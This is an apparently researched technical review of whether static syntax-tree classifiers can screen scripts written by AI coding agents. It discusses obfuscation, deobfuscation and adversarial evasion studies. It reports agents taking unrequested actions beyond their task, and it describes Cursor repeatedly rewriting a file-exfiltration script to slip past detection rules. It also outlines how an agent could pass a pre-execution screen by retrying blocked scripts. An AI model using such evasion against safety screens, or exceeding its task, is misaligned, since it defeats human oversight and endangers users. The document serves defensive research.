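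Pianese and colleagues also analyzed the scripts without running them. Between 7% and 21% of the generated scripts had syntax errors that stopped PowerShell from parsing them, which would matter little to a screen because such scripts can't run. The researchers also used Microsoft's code checker, which uses the syntax tree to find departures from good practice. By this measure, the generated malware was only slightly tidier than human malware. The checker found no problems in 42% to 44% of the generated scripts, compared with 39% of the real ones. All of these figures are for the full-precision models, and most of the compressed versions tested did worse.

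### What should transfer and what may not

Recurring combinations of actions are the most likely to transfer. A program that steals files has to find them, read them and send them somewhere, whoever writes it. In the Lua study the steps stayed the same while the trees changed, and in the PowerShell study the behaviour stayed similar while the text changed. A classifier that has learned such combinations should therefore catch some agent-written malware. This is an inference, because neither study ran a static malware classifier, and nobody knows how much of SCORE's accuracy comes from such combinations. The classifier could also raise false alarms when an agent carries out a similar combination for a good reason, as in the installation example.

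SCORE's accuracy on reused toolkits may not transfer to code written by agents. Attackers often copy existing tools. SCORE caught all 108 test scripts from the Meterpreter family, named after a ready-made remote-control program, and all 34 from a family of Python keyloggers. A model that writes a keylogger from scratch doesn't have to reuse the names, messages or structure of a known one, although it might reproduce parts of one from its training data.

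One of SCORE's results suggests that the model doesn't rely only on recognising toolkits. Erdemir and colleagues report that it caught 842 of the 857 malicious test scripts for which the labelling tool could find no family name, or 98.2%, which is as good as its overall rate. But the training set can still contain scripts closely related to these, since a missing family name may only mean that the antivirus vendors didn't agree on one.

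Coding style could cause errors in both directions. If SCORE learned to associate tidy, well-commented code with benign GitHub projects, it might miss tidy malware written by an agent. It could also flag harmless scripts whose text looks unlike anything in its benign set. The published results don't show which effect is larger, because they don't separate the influence of style from that of behaviour. A model could test this directly by rewriting known malicious and benign scripts in its own style without changing what they do, so that SCORE's verdicts on the originals and the rewrites can be compared.

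The effect of length is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Half of SCORE's training files are malicious, but the share is 60% among the 40% of files larger than 1.2 megabytes and about 43% among the rest. Agents are unlikely to write files that large, so a model that used size as a feature would be slightly more likely to label their code benign. It would raise fewer false alarms and miss more malware.

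That estimate groups together all files under 1.2 megabytes, but an agent's scripts are mostly at the very bottom of that range. Most of SCORE's misses come from cutting files off at its node limit, which would rarely affect a script of a few dozen lines. But a one-line command may produce fewer than ten nodes, which would leave the model's input almost entirely padding. If the smallest file in the dataset really is 4.2 kilobytes, as Erdemir and colleagues state, nobody has trained or tested SCORE on anything as short as a typical agent command.

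## Allowing for encoded, renamed and packed code

Much obfuscation isn't aimed at any particular classifier. Attackers run their scripts through ready-made tools, and so do companies that want to protect their code. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a deobfuscation tool at Google, lists proprietary algorithms and sensitive addresses among the things developers have good reason to hide. Obfuscation is too common in Android apps to be useful evidence of bad intent. A study cited in *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) classified 56% of about 549,000 apps as obfuscated. A coding agent may also encode a file in Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, just to get it through a shell command intact.

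A screen therefore has to handle obfuscated code even when nobody is trying to evade it. Obfuscation can make the screen miss malware, or flag harmless code because it looks strange.

### What each kind of obfuscation changes

The table shows how the main families of obfuscation affect the two kinds of information in SCORE-T.

| Family | Effect on the syntax tree | Effect on the byte-strings |
|---|---|---|
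| Renaming variables and functions | none | new text wherever a changed name occurs |
| Encoding strings | extra nodes for the decoding step | unreadable text instead of readable text |
| Adding dead code, which never affects the result | extra nodes among the original ones | extra text among the original text |
| Altering control flow | new loops and branches, with statements in new places | mostly the same text for single statements, in a different order |
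| Packing | a few nodes for the unpacking step instead of the program's own | one long encoded string instead of the program |

Real tools combine these families. Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Obfuscated to Obvious*, count 20 obfuscation techniques for JavaScript, two of which combine others. Minification is meant to shorten code so that web pages load faster, but it has some of the same effects. Fass distinguishes a simple form, which shortens names and deletes spaces, from an advanced form that also merges functions and rewrites conditions. Only the advanced form changes the syntax tree much.

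Obfuscation in malicious Python packages mostly comes from the milder families. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* found 92 malicious packages, of which 40 used obfuscation. All 40 used Base64 or a similar encoding, and only two split or reordered strings. Gao and colleagues likewise report that most malicious packages hide only the values they pass to functions. The function calls stay visible, which helps a classifier that reads the syntax tree.

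### SCORE's claim about its features

Erdemir and colleagues write in the SCORE preprint that their features capture syntactic structure and so "remain unaltered" when attackers rename functions, switch libraries or obfuscate values and strings.

Renaming leaves node types unchanged but alters SCORE-T's features, because SCORE-T pairs every node with its raw text. In the three-line script that sets `r` to 2 and prints it, renaming `r` keeps all 13 node types the same. It changes the text of eight nodes if higher nodes include all the text they cover, or of two if only the lowest nodes have text. JaSt ignores text, so renaming would not change its features.

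The practical loss from renaming may still be small, because a script has to call existing programs and library functions by their real names, and most lines in Bash begin with such a name. Erdemir and colleagues similarly argue that functions and commands give the model ample information. But they report no test on renamed copies of the same scripts, so the size of the loss is unknown.

The claim is weaker for the other changes. Switching to another library can change which functions a script calls and how, and encoding a string adds a decoding step. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (Ren, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on strings. JaSt's false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 34.5% after a tool renamed the variables and encoded the strings in JavaScript files. JaSt doesn't use names, so the treatment of strings must have changed the trees considerably.

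### The robustness table

Erdemir and colleagues also looked for obfuscated scripts in their test set and measured how often SCORE's best model labelled them correctly. The last column below is derived from their figures.

| Obfuscation label | Scripts | Share of the test set | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 3,349 | 44.7% | 98.4% | 54 |
| XOR | 5 | 0.07% | 100% | 0 |
| ROT13 | 6,937 | 92.5% | 98.9% | 73 |
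| PowerShell encoded command | 17 | 0.2% | 70.6% | 5 |

The 6,937 test scripts in the ROT13 row can't all be encoded in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and makes a script unreadable until it is decoded. The test set has only 3,750 malicious scripts, so at least 3,187 of the scripts in this row must be benign, or 85% of all the benign scripts in the test. Ordinary files from GitHub and new cloud machines are hardly ever in ROT13. The method used to detect ROT13 must have picked up something that most scripts contain, and the model's accuracy in this row is almost the same as on the whole test set. The December 2025 version of the paper by Erdemir and colleagues leaves out this row and the PowerShell one.

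XOR encryption combines data with a key, bit by bit. Five correct verdicts out of five are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 55%, since a model with that accuracy would get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The PowerShell sample is also very small, with 12 correct verdicts out of 17, but it is the only one on which the model clearly performed poorly.

The model's accuracy on scripts labelled Base64 is 98.4%. SCORE's headline rates imply about 78 errors in all. If the table comes from the same run, 54 of those errors were on these scripts, an error rate of 1.6%, against about 0.6% for all the other scripts. The model raised only six or seven false alarms in the whole test, so nearly all of the 54 must be missed malware. Scripts labelled Base64 would then make up about two thirds of the malware the model missed, or slightly more.

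The true positive rate for these scripts depends on how many of the 3,349 are malicious, which the papers don't report. The model caught over 98% of the malicious ones if all of them are, and about 97% if half are. Either would be a good result if the scripts are actually obfuscated. But Erdemir and colleagues call them only "potentially obfuscated" and don't explain how they identified them, so a script that merely loads a Base64 library might count.

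Even with perfect labels, the table couldn't show how much obfuscation reduces accuracy, because it doesn't include unobfuscated versions of the same scripts. The model may also have classified some scripts correctly because they closely resembled its training scripts, even if it doesn't handle obfuscation well in general.

Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may not produce meaningful features if a script is entirely packed, or if its control flow and data flow are heavily disguised along with its strings. The model could then treat the whole script as a single obfuscated token, or misread parts of it, and misclassify it. The model doesn't decode anything, so it learns from the training set whether scripts with a certain kind of obfuscation tend to be malicious or benign.

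### Mistaking obfuscation for malice

That last point is both a strength and a weakness. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes malicious from benign scripts in its training set, including obfuscation if that is more common among the malicious ones. Erdemir and colleagues report that this is true of their training set.

Ren and colleagues tested how large this effect can be, using JaSt, JStap and two older detectors of malicious JavaScript, CUJO and ZOZZLE. They trained each detector on sets where only the benign half or only the malicious half was obfuscated, then tested it on all four combinations of plain and obfuscated halves. The next table shows JStap's accuracy, averaged over six obfuscation techniques.

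| Training set | Plain, benign | Obfuscated, benign | Plain, malicious | Obfuscated, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the malware is obfuscated | 100% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Only the benign code is obfuscated | 22.4% | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |

JStap would have scored perfectly on a test set with the same bias as its training set, even though it had mostly learned to detect obfuscation. The other three detectors showed the same pattern, though less strongly in some cases. These training sets were extreme and SCORE's is mixed, so SCORE's bias is presumably much weaker. But its high accuracy on obfuscated scripts doesn't rule out this problem, because a model that used obfuscation as a sign of malice would also do well on obfuscated malware.

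When the training data was less artificial, the direction of the errors varied between detectors. Ren and colleagues trained the detectors on JavaScript files as collected and tested them on obfuscated versions of other files. On average, CUJO's false positive rate (FPR) rose from 13.5% to 80.4%, and JaSt's from 0.2% to 21.5%. JStap raised hardly any more false alarms but missed 22.3% of the malware instead of 0.5%. The FPR of a classifier based on CodeBERT rose from 0.3% to 77.5%, so using a larger, text-based model does not prevent this kind of error.

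Minified code is a partial exception. The four detectors flagged benign minified files about as rarely as the originals, but three of them missed 8% to 29% of the minified malware, and the fourth, CUJO, missed 4.7%. One likely reason is that many benign training files came from popular websites, where minified code is normal, so the detectors learned to associate it with harmless scripts. If so, a different training set could bias them against minified code instead.

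Adding obfuscated files to the training set helped only when the same tool had obfuscated the test files. In that case, JStap missed 0.5% of the malware and had an FPR of 1.0%. With different tools, its errors returned to roughly their earlier level. Ren and colleagues also compared the ten 4-grams that mattered most to JStap after training on plain files with the top ten after training on obfuscated files. No 4-gram appeared in both lists, which supports their view that the detector had learned new superficial differences rather than a lasting sign of malice.

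Commercial products also miss more malware when its code has been transformed. Ren and colleagues submitted 1,462 malicious files to VirusTotal and chose eight engines that detected nearly all of them. Those engines missed about 34% of the files after minification and 40% to 50% after the other techniques. They raised almost no false alarms on benign files, except on those transformed with one technique that makes code stop working if someone reformats it.

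*An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* covers only JavaScript, but *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) covers Python, one of SCORE's languages. The researchers ran 1,019 benign and 1,050 malicious packages through a single tool that renames variables, encodes strings and alters control flow. Because both sets were obfuscated in the same way, obfuscation could no longer help to tell them apart.

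| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False alarms after | Missed malware after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (handwritten rules) | 94.1% | 89.6% | 25 | 181 |
| Cerebro | 89.1% | 78.0% | 213 | 242 |
| SAP (random forest) | 86.7% | 65.8% | 154 | 553 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96.7% | 68.6% | 637 | 13 |
| PyGuard | 99.5% | 98.3% | 25 | 10 |

GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI that newer models have surpassed, flagged 637 of the 1,019 benign packages. It seems to have treated the unreadable code as suspicious in itself. PyGuard, the detector the paper introduces, also uses GPT-4.1, but first has it list the sensitive actions in the code in order, such as opening a connection and then redirecting a program's input to it. PyGuard then compares this sequence with 304 patterns from known packages and, in unclear cases, has the model judge the code alongside similar examples.

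The drop in false alarms from 637 to 25 suggests that the mistake isn't inherent in language models and that a classifier does better if it must base its verdict on actions. PyGuard had an easier task than classifying packed code, though, because the one tool used in this test didn't change the order of the function calls.

Nobody has published the equivalent test for SCORE, but its false alarms on hand-typed numbers and non-English characters fit the pattern. Agent-written scripts that contain an embedded image or a Base64 test file might also trigger false alarms.

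Even a small share of such scripts could lower the classifier's precision. Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's harmless scripts contains encoded data, and the classifier flags a fifth of those. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the FPR, which more than doubles SCORE's published 0.17%. If 1 script in 1,000 is malicious, precision falls from about 36% to about 21%. The 1-in-100 and one-fifth figures are guesses, but a team could replace them with real ones by logging its agents' scripts.

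One response is to make obfuscation a separate label. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) describes a model for detecting obfuscation in logs of executed commands. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), a study of scripts that websites use to identify visitors' browsers, suggests separate classifiers for obfuscated and ordinary scripts. Once a script is labeled as obfuscated, a screen can also try to undo the obfuscation before classifying it.

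### Deobfuscation before classification

An obfuscated script has to recover its original instructions before it can carry them out. *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that uses this fact to deobfuscate scripts through their syntax trees. The tool splits the tree into subtrees, each covering one piece of the script, and a classifier picks out the pieces that look obfuscated. Starting with the smallest, the tool carries out the recovery step for each piece and puts the result back into the script. For example, a string assembled from fragments becomes one readable string.

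Li and colleagues tested the tool on PowerShell attack scripts. Obfuscation had reduced the scripts' similarity to the originals to 0.5%, and the tool raised it to around 80%. Windows Defender's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 75.0%, and VirusTotal's from 2.65% to 90.0%. Neither raised false alarms on the benign scripts after deobfuscation. This is useful because, in an earlier experiment with the same kinds of scripts, three of VirusTotal's engines had flagged any encoding they found, even in harmless files.

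The tool took just under half a second for an average script of 5.4 kilobytes, about ten times as long as SCORE's sequential model takes to classify one. It is also not purely static, because it executes parts of the script to recover code. Later tools rely more on execution. *PowerPeeler* (2024) presents a fully dynamic method for PowerShell, and the tool that Pianese and colleagues used to clean their malware collection runs scripts in a sandbox. After that step, 11% of their samples still contained at least one line flagged as obfuscated, and the researchers had to continue by hand.

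For JavaScript, Zhou and colleagues built JSimplifier, which combines analysis of the syntax tree with controlled execution and then has a language model choose readable names. The tool handled all 20 of the obfuscation techniques they considered and produced correct code on the harmless scripts they had obfuscated for the test. It also shortened the code by 88% on a standard measure of program length. These are good results for analysts who have to read malware, but the researchers did not test whether a classifier makes fewer mistakes on the simplified code.

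*Breaking Obfuscation* (2025) measured how much deobfuscating code first improves classification. After a language model deobfuscated malicious and benign JavaScript, the F1 score of a CodeBERT classifier rose from 0.855 to 0.898, and that of an LSTM, the kind of network in SCORE's sequential model, rose from 0.806 to 0.858. Graph-based classifiers gained slightly less on average. These gains are worthwhile, but the classifiers still make many errors.

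A language model asked to deobfuscate a script can also return clean code that behaves differently from the original. In *JsDeObsBench* (2025), the best model for syntax returned valid code for 92.8% of the malware samples, but the best score for preserving behaviour was only 25%. GPT-4o refused some of the requests because they involved malware. A screen that classified only the rewritten code might clear a harmful script because the rewrite was faulty. It is safer to classify both versions and flag the script if either looks malicious, though a false alarm on either version would then flag a harmless script.

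*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) reports that deobfuscating code first tended to help language models that solved more than about 70% of the programming tasks with plain code, and tended to harm weaker ones. The paper does not examine malware detection.

Language models have had more trouble with encryption than with encoding. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid an internet address in 336 harmless JavaScript programs and asked five language models to find it. Four of the five found it every time after renaming, Base64 encoding, dead code or more complex restructuring. When the researchers encrypted the address, even with simple XOR, success fell to nearly zero, although the key and the decryption routine were both in the file. Some models guessed, and a single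 wrong address accounted for 206 of the false answers.

Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones may well decrypt a short XOR string correctly. A model that can run code could execute the decryption routine, but the screen would then need a safe place to run it.

All these deobfuscation tools are for PowerShell or JavaScript, so adding deobfuscation to a screen for Bash, Python and Perl would require a version for each language. Each version would first have to parse the obfuscated script. Lu and Leblanc (2026), in *A Cross-Language Framework for Malicious Script Deobfuscation*, found that a neural network handled fragments of obfuscated code better than ordinary parsers did, especially in JavaScript. SCORE would probably also need retraining on deobfuscated scripts, because it was trained on scripts that were still encoded.

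### Theoretical limits

Erdemir and colleagues explain how easily renaming, altered control flow and hidden values defeat signatures, citing *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Andreas Moser, Christopher Kruegel and Engin Kirda, 2007). Better static tools can't remove every obstacle, because no static method can be right about every program.

The reason is the halting problem, which also makes Perl impossible to parse perfectly. For example, if a script deletes files after a long computation, no program can always determine whether it will reach the deletion. Henry Rice later extended Turing's result to practically any question about what programs do, including whether they ever send data to a certain address.

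These theorems rule out a perfect classifier, but they don't establish how often an imperfect one must be wrong. SCORE only estimates a probability, and most scripts, malicious or not, contain no computation of this kind. A screen can also refuse to decide and pass the script to a person. The theorems are therefore a reason not to treat a static classifier's "benign" verdict as proof, but they aren't a reason to avoid using one.

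A more practical limit is that the file may lack information needed to recover the code. If a script contains both encrypted code and the key, a sufficiently capable tool can recover the code. If the script gets the key from a server when it runs, the file alone may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues exclude such schemes from their tool's scope. When a script downloads its harmful part, that part isn't in the file at all.

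In both cases, a classifier can classify only the visible code that fetches something and runs it. SCORE's training data includes many such downloaders, but code that installs harmless software can look much the same.

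## Published tests against authors who adapt to the detector

SCORE's true positive rate (TPR) of 98.1% comes from scripts by attackers who could not see its verdicts. Some had probably adapted their code to antivirus products, but none had adapted it to SCORE. An adaptive author, meaning a person or model that changes code in response to what a detector flags, can keep only the versions that pass. A TPR measured on a fixed collection doesn't show how often such an author would succeed. Erdemir and colleagues tested only obfuscation already in their collection, and nobody appears to have published a test in which an author adapts to SCORE, so the available evidence comes from other detectors.

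### Rewriting and retrying

Suppose an author submits *n* versions of the same malicious script, and the classifier catches each version with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one version passes is:

```
1 − TPRⁿ
```

At a TPR of 98.1%, the chance that at least one version evades the classifier is about 2% with one attempt, 17% with ten and 85% with a hundred. These figures assume that the versions are independent, which real ones aren't. If they resemble one another, the classifier will tend to label them all the same way, and the author will need more attempts. An author who learns from each detection may need fewer.

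A person has to spend time writing each version and checking that it still works. A coding agent can do both by itself, and models vary their code considerably even without being asked. The agent also learns the verdict of a pre-execution screen, because blocked code doesn't run. It can get past the screen without intending to evade it. If a script is blocked, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, and the classifier may pass a later script by mistake.

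In 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript step by step to evade a static classifier. After each step, a separate tool checked that the program still behaved the same way. *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (The Hacker News, 2024) reports that the classifier's verdict changed from malicious to benign 88% of the time. Fewer of VirusTotal's engines detected the rewritten files, which also looked more natural than the output of ordinary obfuscation tools. The classifier was Palo Alto Networks' own, so the company had little reason to exaggerate how often it failed, although it also sells the improved version.

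Unit 42 then retrained the classifier on tens of thousands of rewritten files. OODA Loop's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* reports the company's statement that its detection of malicious JavaScript "in the wild" rose by 10%. That gain is on malware already in circulation, and the retrained classifier might do much worse against code rewritten again to evade it. The 88% figure is for one JavaScript classifier and can't be applied to SCORE, though rewriting and retrying isn't specific to JavaScript.

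### HideNoSeek

An author can also evade a detector without seeing any of its verdicts. *HideNoSeek* (Fass, Backes and Stock, 2019) describes a program that gives a malicious JavaScript file the exact syntax tree of an existing harmless script. A detector that reads only node types then receives the same input for both files, so it must either miss the malicious one or flag the harmless one.

The researchers, who had also worked on JaSt and JStap, began with 23 structurally different malicious scripts and some variants. They removed the obfuscation and produced 118,052 files with syntax trees copied from harmless scripts, such as those on popular websites. They then tested JaSt and their own versions of CUJO and ZOZZLE, each trained on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. The table shows the share of malicious files that each detector caught, averaged over five training runs.

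| Detector | Input | Ordinary malware (61 files) | Obfuscation removed (37 files) | Tree copied (118,052 files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaSt | node types | 85% | 3% | 0.02% |
| CUJO | tokens | 84% | 1% | 0.01% |
| ZOZZLE | tree and text | 72% | 5% | 0.003% |

The study is best known for the last column, where JaSt missed 99.98% of the files. But the detectors had already failed on the plain versions, before the program copied any syntax tree. The detectors seem to have learned mainly to recognise obfuscation, a problem that Ren and colleagues later measured in more detail.

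This matters for coding agents, whose malicious scripts would often be unobfuscated. SCORE may do better on such scripts, since it caught at least two short, readable downloaders that VirusTotal's engines had missed. The published results don't separate unobfuscated scripts from obfuscated ones, so its detection rate on unobfuscated malware is unknown.

ZOZZLE's result is the most relevant to SCORE, because both use the text as well as the tree. A malicious file's text differs from that of the harmless script whose tree it copies, so ZOZZLE could in principle have told them apart, but it still caught the fewest malicious files. SCORE might do better because its network can learn from combinations of features, while ZOZZLE uses a simple statistical method that treats each feature as separate evidence. Raw text also appears to account for most of SCORE's detection, so a copied tree might not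 be enough to fool it, though only a test on SCORE could settle this.

Fass and colleagues next replaced half of the malicious training files with files that had copied trees. The retrained detectors caught 92% to 96% of the remaining files with copied trees, but JaSt now flagged all of the roughly 5,900 harmless scripts whose trees the detected files had copied. ZOZZLE flagged 89% of the corresponding scripts. These percentages cover only scripts whose trees the program had copied, so they are not false positive rates (FPRs) for harmless scripts in general. They show that retraining can't help a detector whose input is the same for a malicious file and the harmless script it copies. Retraining can help SCORE only to the extent that its model learns to use the differences in the text.

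The number of generated files overstates how much working malware the program produced. The researchers tested 88 files, chosen from those that already ran without errors, and confirmed the intended behaviour in 59, sometimes only after activating the malicious part by hand.

Fass and colleagues note that dynamic analysis could still detect the disguised files if it received them. But dynamic analysis is slow, so many systems use a static detector to choose which files to run in isolation, and a file that fools the detector is never run there. A pre-execution screen that escalates only the scripts its classifier flags has the same weakness.

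### Less exact disguises

A year later, Hansen, De Carli and Davidson tested JaSt in *Assessing Adaptive Attacks Against Trained JavaScript Classifiers*, using evasion methods, some of which don't need an exact copy of a syntax tree. They trained a separate classifier for each of about 300 websites, using the site's own scripts as the benign examples. In cross-validation, JaSt missed 0.5% of ordinary malicious scripts and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. It missed 15%, 46% or 47% of the adapted scripts, depending on the method.

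Those averages combine very different results for different scripts. The method with the 46% rate produced successful versions of only 8 of the 1,291 malicious scripts, but those 8 worked against 78% of the sites' classifiers. The method with the 15% rate generated many versions of each script, and most failed, but on average it found at least one that passed for 68% of the scripts. The 68% matters more for a screen, because an author who can retry needs only one success.

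Knowing how the classifier worked gave the malware author only a small advantage. Hansen and colleagues compared a method that used the trained model with one that used only the site's harmless scripts, on 1,700 combinations of script and website. In 45 of them, the method that used the model succeeded where the other failed. Their version of that method was crude, so the true advantage may be larger, but the result suggests that keeping a classifier's design secret would give limited protection.

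CSPAutoGen, a stricter detector, allows only scripts that match templates made from a site's own code. It let through only 3.1% of the adapted scripts, but it also blocked 11% of harmless scripts that weren't used to make the templates. Such strict matching would probably cause more false alarms with a coding agent, which constantly writes new scripts.

When the researchers added some of the adapted scripts to JaSt's training set, JaSt caught most of the remaining ones, but its false positive rate rose from 6% to 12%. They suspect that JaSt's features can't separate some adapted scripts from harmless ones. SCORE's rate might rise less because, unlike JaSt, it uses the scripts' text.

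### Adversarial training on Python packages

Training a classifier on samples that someone has changed to fool it is called adversarial training. The usual formula is:

```
choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here *x* is a script, *y* is its correct label, *θ* is the model's weights, *δ* is a change that leaves the script's behaviour the same, and *L* measures how wrong the model is. If a permitted change lowers a malicious script's score, *L* goes up, so training concentrates on the changes that fool the model most. Because no program can try every possible change, in practice researchers generate a limited number of changed samples and add them to the training data.

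*One Detector Fits All* (December 2025) applies this method to malicious Python packages. For each package, a search program used six kinds of change, including encoding and renaming, to try to lower the detector's score. The simulated author therefore had more information than a coding agent would get from a verdict of "allow" or "block". The table gives each detector's TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | Ordinary packages | Changed packages |
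|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (handwritten rules) | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost after adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

The 86.8% figure is stronger evidence than a test on leftover samples would be, because the researchers reran the search against the retrained model. But the search used the same six kinds of change as before. Ren and colleagues found that training on one tool's obfuscation helped very little against another's, so an author who invents a new kind of change might be much better at evading the model.

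Adversarial training did not worsen performance on ordinary packages in this test. To see whether that held in real use, the researchers ran the original and retrained XGBoost models on 122,398 releases uploaded to the Python Package Index over 80 days. Of 354 malicious releases, the retrained model caught 246 and the original caught 242. The retrained model found six more obfuscated packages and two fewer plain ones. Both models caught only about 69% of the malware, compared with 95% on the test set.

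The gain of four could easily be luck, because the researchers used these same uploads to choose how many changed samples to include in training. They tried ten amounts, and only one beat the original model. The TPR fell to 41% when they included all the changed samples.

A later collection of 91,949 releases is a better check because it played no part in that choice. The adversarially trained model caught 153 of its 216 malicious releases, and the original caught 147. After the researchers added the earlier uploads to the training data, the adversarially trained model caught 180 and the original caught 167. Newer examples helped the original model more than adversarial training did (20 additional detections compared with 6), and combining the two worked best.

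An FPR of 1% would be too high for most pre-execution screens. If 1 script in 1,000 were malicious and its author had adapted it in these ways, a TPR of 86.8% would give a precision of about 8%. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the adapted packages.

The XGBoost model's inputs are mainly counts of features such as calls to sensitive functions and signs of encoding, whereas SCORE's network takes a sequence of tree nodes with their text. The six kinds of change would alter SCORE's input too, so its TPR would probably fall, and adversarial training might recover part of the loss. The two models are too different to estimate the size of either effect from the XGBoost results.

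### Adversarial training on Linux commands

Coding agents often run single commands, which are much shorter than the files in the other tests. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024), Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues trained classifiers to detect reverse shells in Linux command lines. A reverse shell makes a machine connect to an attacker's computer and accept commands from it. "Living off the land" means using programs that are already installed, which makes the commands harder to tell from ordinary administration.

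The harmless commands came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines, with the test commands recorded a month after the training commands. The researchers generated the malicious commands from known patterns and kept 30% of the patterns for testing. Their best model, a set of boosted decision trees, caught 99.94% of the malicious commands at an FPR of 0.001%. That FPR is far stricter than SCORE's. However, it corresponds to only about two false alarms among roughly 235,000 harmless test commands, so the true rate could be several times higher.

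Trizna and colleagues then simulated an attacker who sees neither scores nor verdicts but can make informed guesses. They tested four models against three methods. Adding harmless text to the commands reduced detection by most of the models, though the boosted trees still recognised at least 93% of the commands. Rewriting parts of the commands reduced detection to zero for both the boosted trees and a convolutional network at the highest setting. When they combined both methods at full strength, the best model caught 39%.

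After adversarial training, the combined method no longer worked against any of the four models, and their results on the original test commands did not get worse. This is a better outcome than Hansen and colleagues had with JaSt, perhaps because the models took text as input, had to recognise only one kind of attack, and were trained on much the same changes as they were tested on. Trizna and colleagues acknowledge that changes left out of training could still succeed, although they expect the rules of the shell language to limit how many there are.

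An analysis of the boosted trees shows that the original model relied heavily on a few fragments, such as parts of network addresses. After adversarial training, the model relied more on signs of the company's normal activity. That makes it harder to fool with small changes, but it may tie the model to one company's habits. A coding agent's harmless commands could look quite different from that company's, so a team would probably need to retrain the model on its own agents' commands and measure the false alarms again.

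The models also read commands from a system log, after the shell has processed them. Many disguises disappear at that stage, and the researchers tested only changes that would remain visible in the log. A pre-execution screen reads commands before that processing, so it would face a wider range of changes. The study is evidence that adversarial training can work on short commands, but it gives no estimate for SCORE, which Erdemir and colleagues trained on many kinds of malware and mostly on much longer files.

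### Seven versions of one shell script

In June 2026, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork published *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, which includes a test in which an AI coding tool adapted to the detector. They asked Cursor, an AI code editor with an agent mode, for a shell script that packs a folder into an archive and sends it to a server. For safety, they used a test folder and ran the server on the same machine.

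The researchers then had Cursor write rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns of text or bytes, and these rules detected the script. Cursor next rewrote the script to do the same job without triggering the rules, then updated the rules to catch the new version. It repeated this cycle until it had rewritten the script six times. Each rewrite evaded all the rules in force at the time, and each update caught the latest version.

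Adapting to the detector took the researchers little effort in this study. Cursor carried out the last five rounds from a single instruction, and the researchers did not have to edit the scripts. Cursor could read the rules and run the detector without limit, which is more access than most authors would have. In preliminary tests, several other AI coding tools restricted help with explicitly malicious requests, but Cursor did not.

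The experiment is much weaker evidence about static analysis in general. The YARA rules were narrow signatures built around details such as the name of the test folder and the program that sent the file. Roedig and colleagues note that a person would probably have written more general rules. The same tool also wrote both the scripts and the rules, so a weakness in its rules made its own next task easier. The researchers didn't test the rules on harmless scripts, so nobody knows how much more general the rules could have been without causing false alarms.

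Above all, the study did not include a trained classifier. A syntax-tree classifier doesn't depend on one folder name, so it might have flagged all seven versions. It might also have passed all seven, including the original, because a script that archives and uploads a folder looks much like an ordinary backup. Running SCORE on these scripts would still be a weak test of adaptation, because Cursor wrote them to pass YARA rules and never received a verdict from SCORE.

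Roedig and colleagues also ran all seven versions and recorded their behavior with strace, which lists a program's requests to the operating system, and Falco, which raises alerts about suspicious events on a running machine. Every version read the test folder, created an archive and opened a network connection to the server. The versions used seven different programs to send the archive, but the connection was visible each time. Encoding the folder's name in the script made no difference either, because the script had to use the real name to open the folder.

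The researchers conclude from this that defences should rely more on behaviour. The result supports that view for this script, but the comparison favours the runtime tools because Cursor had instructions to get past the YARA rules but not Falco. Falco's two rules were also as narrow as the signatures. One matched reads from the test folder, and the other matched connections to the test server's exact address and port. More general rules would have to distinguish theft from a real backup, and the study included no harmless programs to test this on.

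Falco also evaluates each event separately, so by itself it can't recognise that a program read a secret file and then opened a connection. The researchers made that link by hand, which was easy because the events happened close together. They did not address malware that reorders its steps, delays them or spreads them across several processes, leaving it for later work. Until someone tests runtime rules against an author trying to avoid them, the seven matching traces show only that behaviour stays the same when the author has no reason to change it.

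## Deciding what to run alongside the classifier

A syntax-tree classifier can judge every script correctly and still let an agent do serious harm, because the harm isn't always in the script.

### Harm outside the code

A classifier that reads only the code can't detect whether the user agreed to an action. The command `rm -r old-reports`, which deletes a folder, has the same text and syntax tree whether the user asked the agent to clear out old reports or to fix a typo.

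*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a gap between what an agent may do and what the user wants it to do at that moment. One study it surveys measured how often agents go beyond their task, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt included a statement of what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers left that statement out. The agent's permissions allowed all of these actions.

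A harmful act can also span several commands. One command might copy a settings file into a folder, and another might pack the folder an hour later and attach it to a bug report. If the file contains a password, the two commands together leak it, although each is routine by itself. SCORE's sequential model can connect distant parts of one script, but it carries no information from one script to the next.

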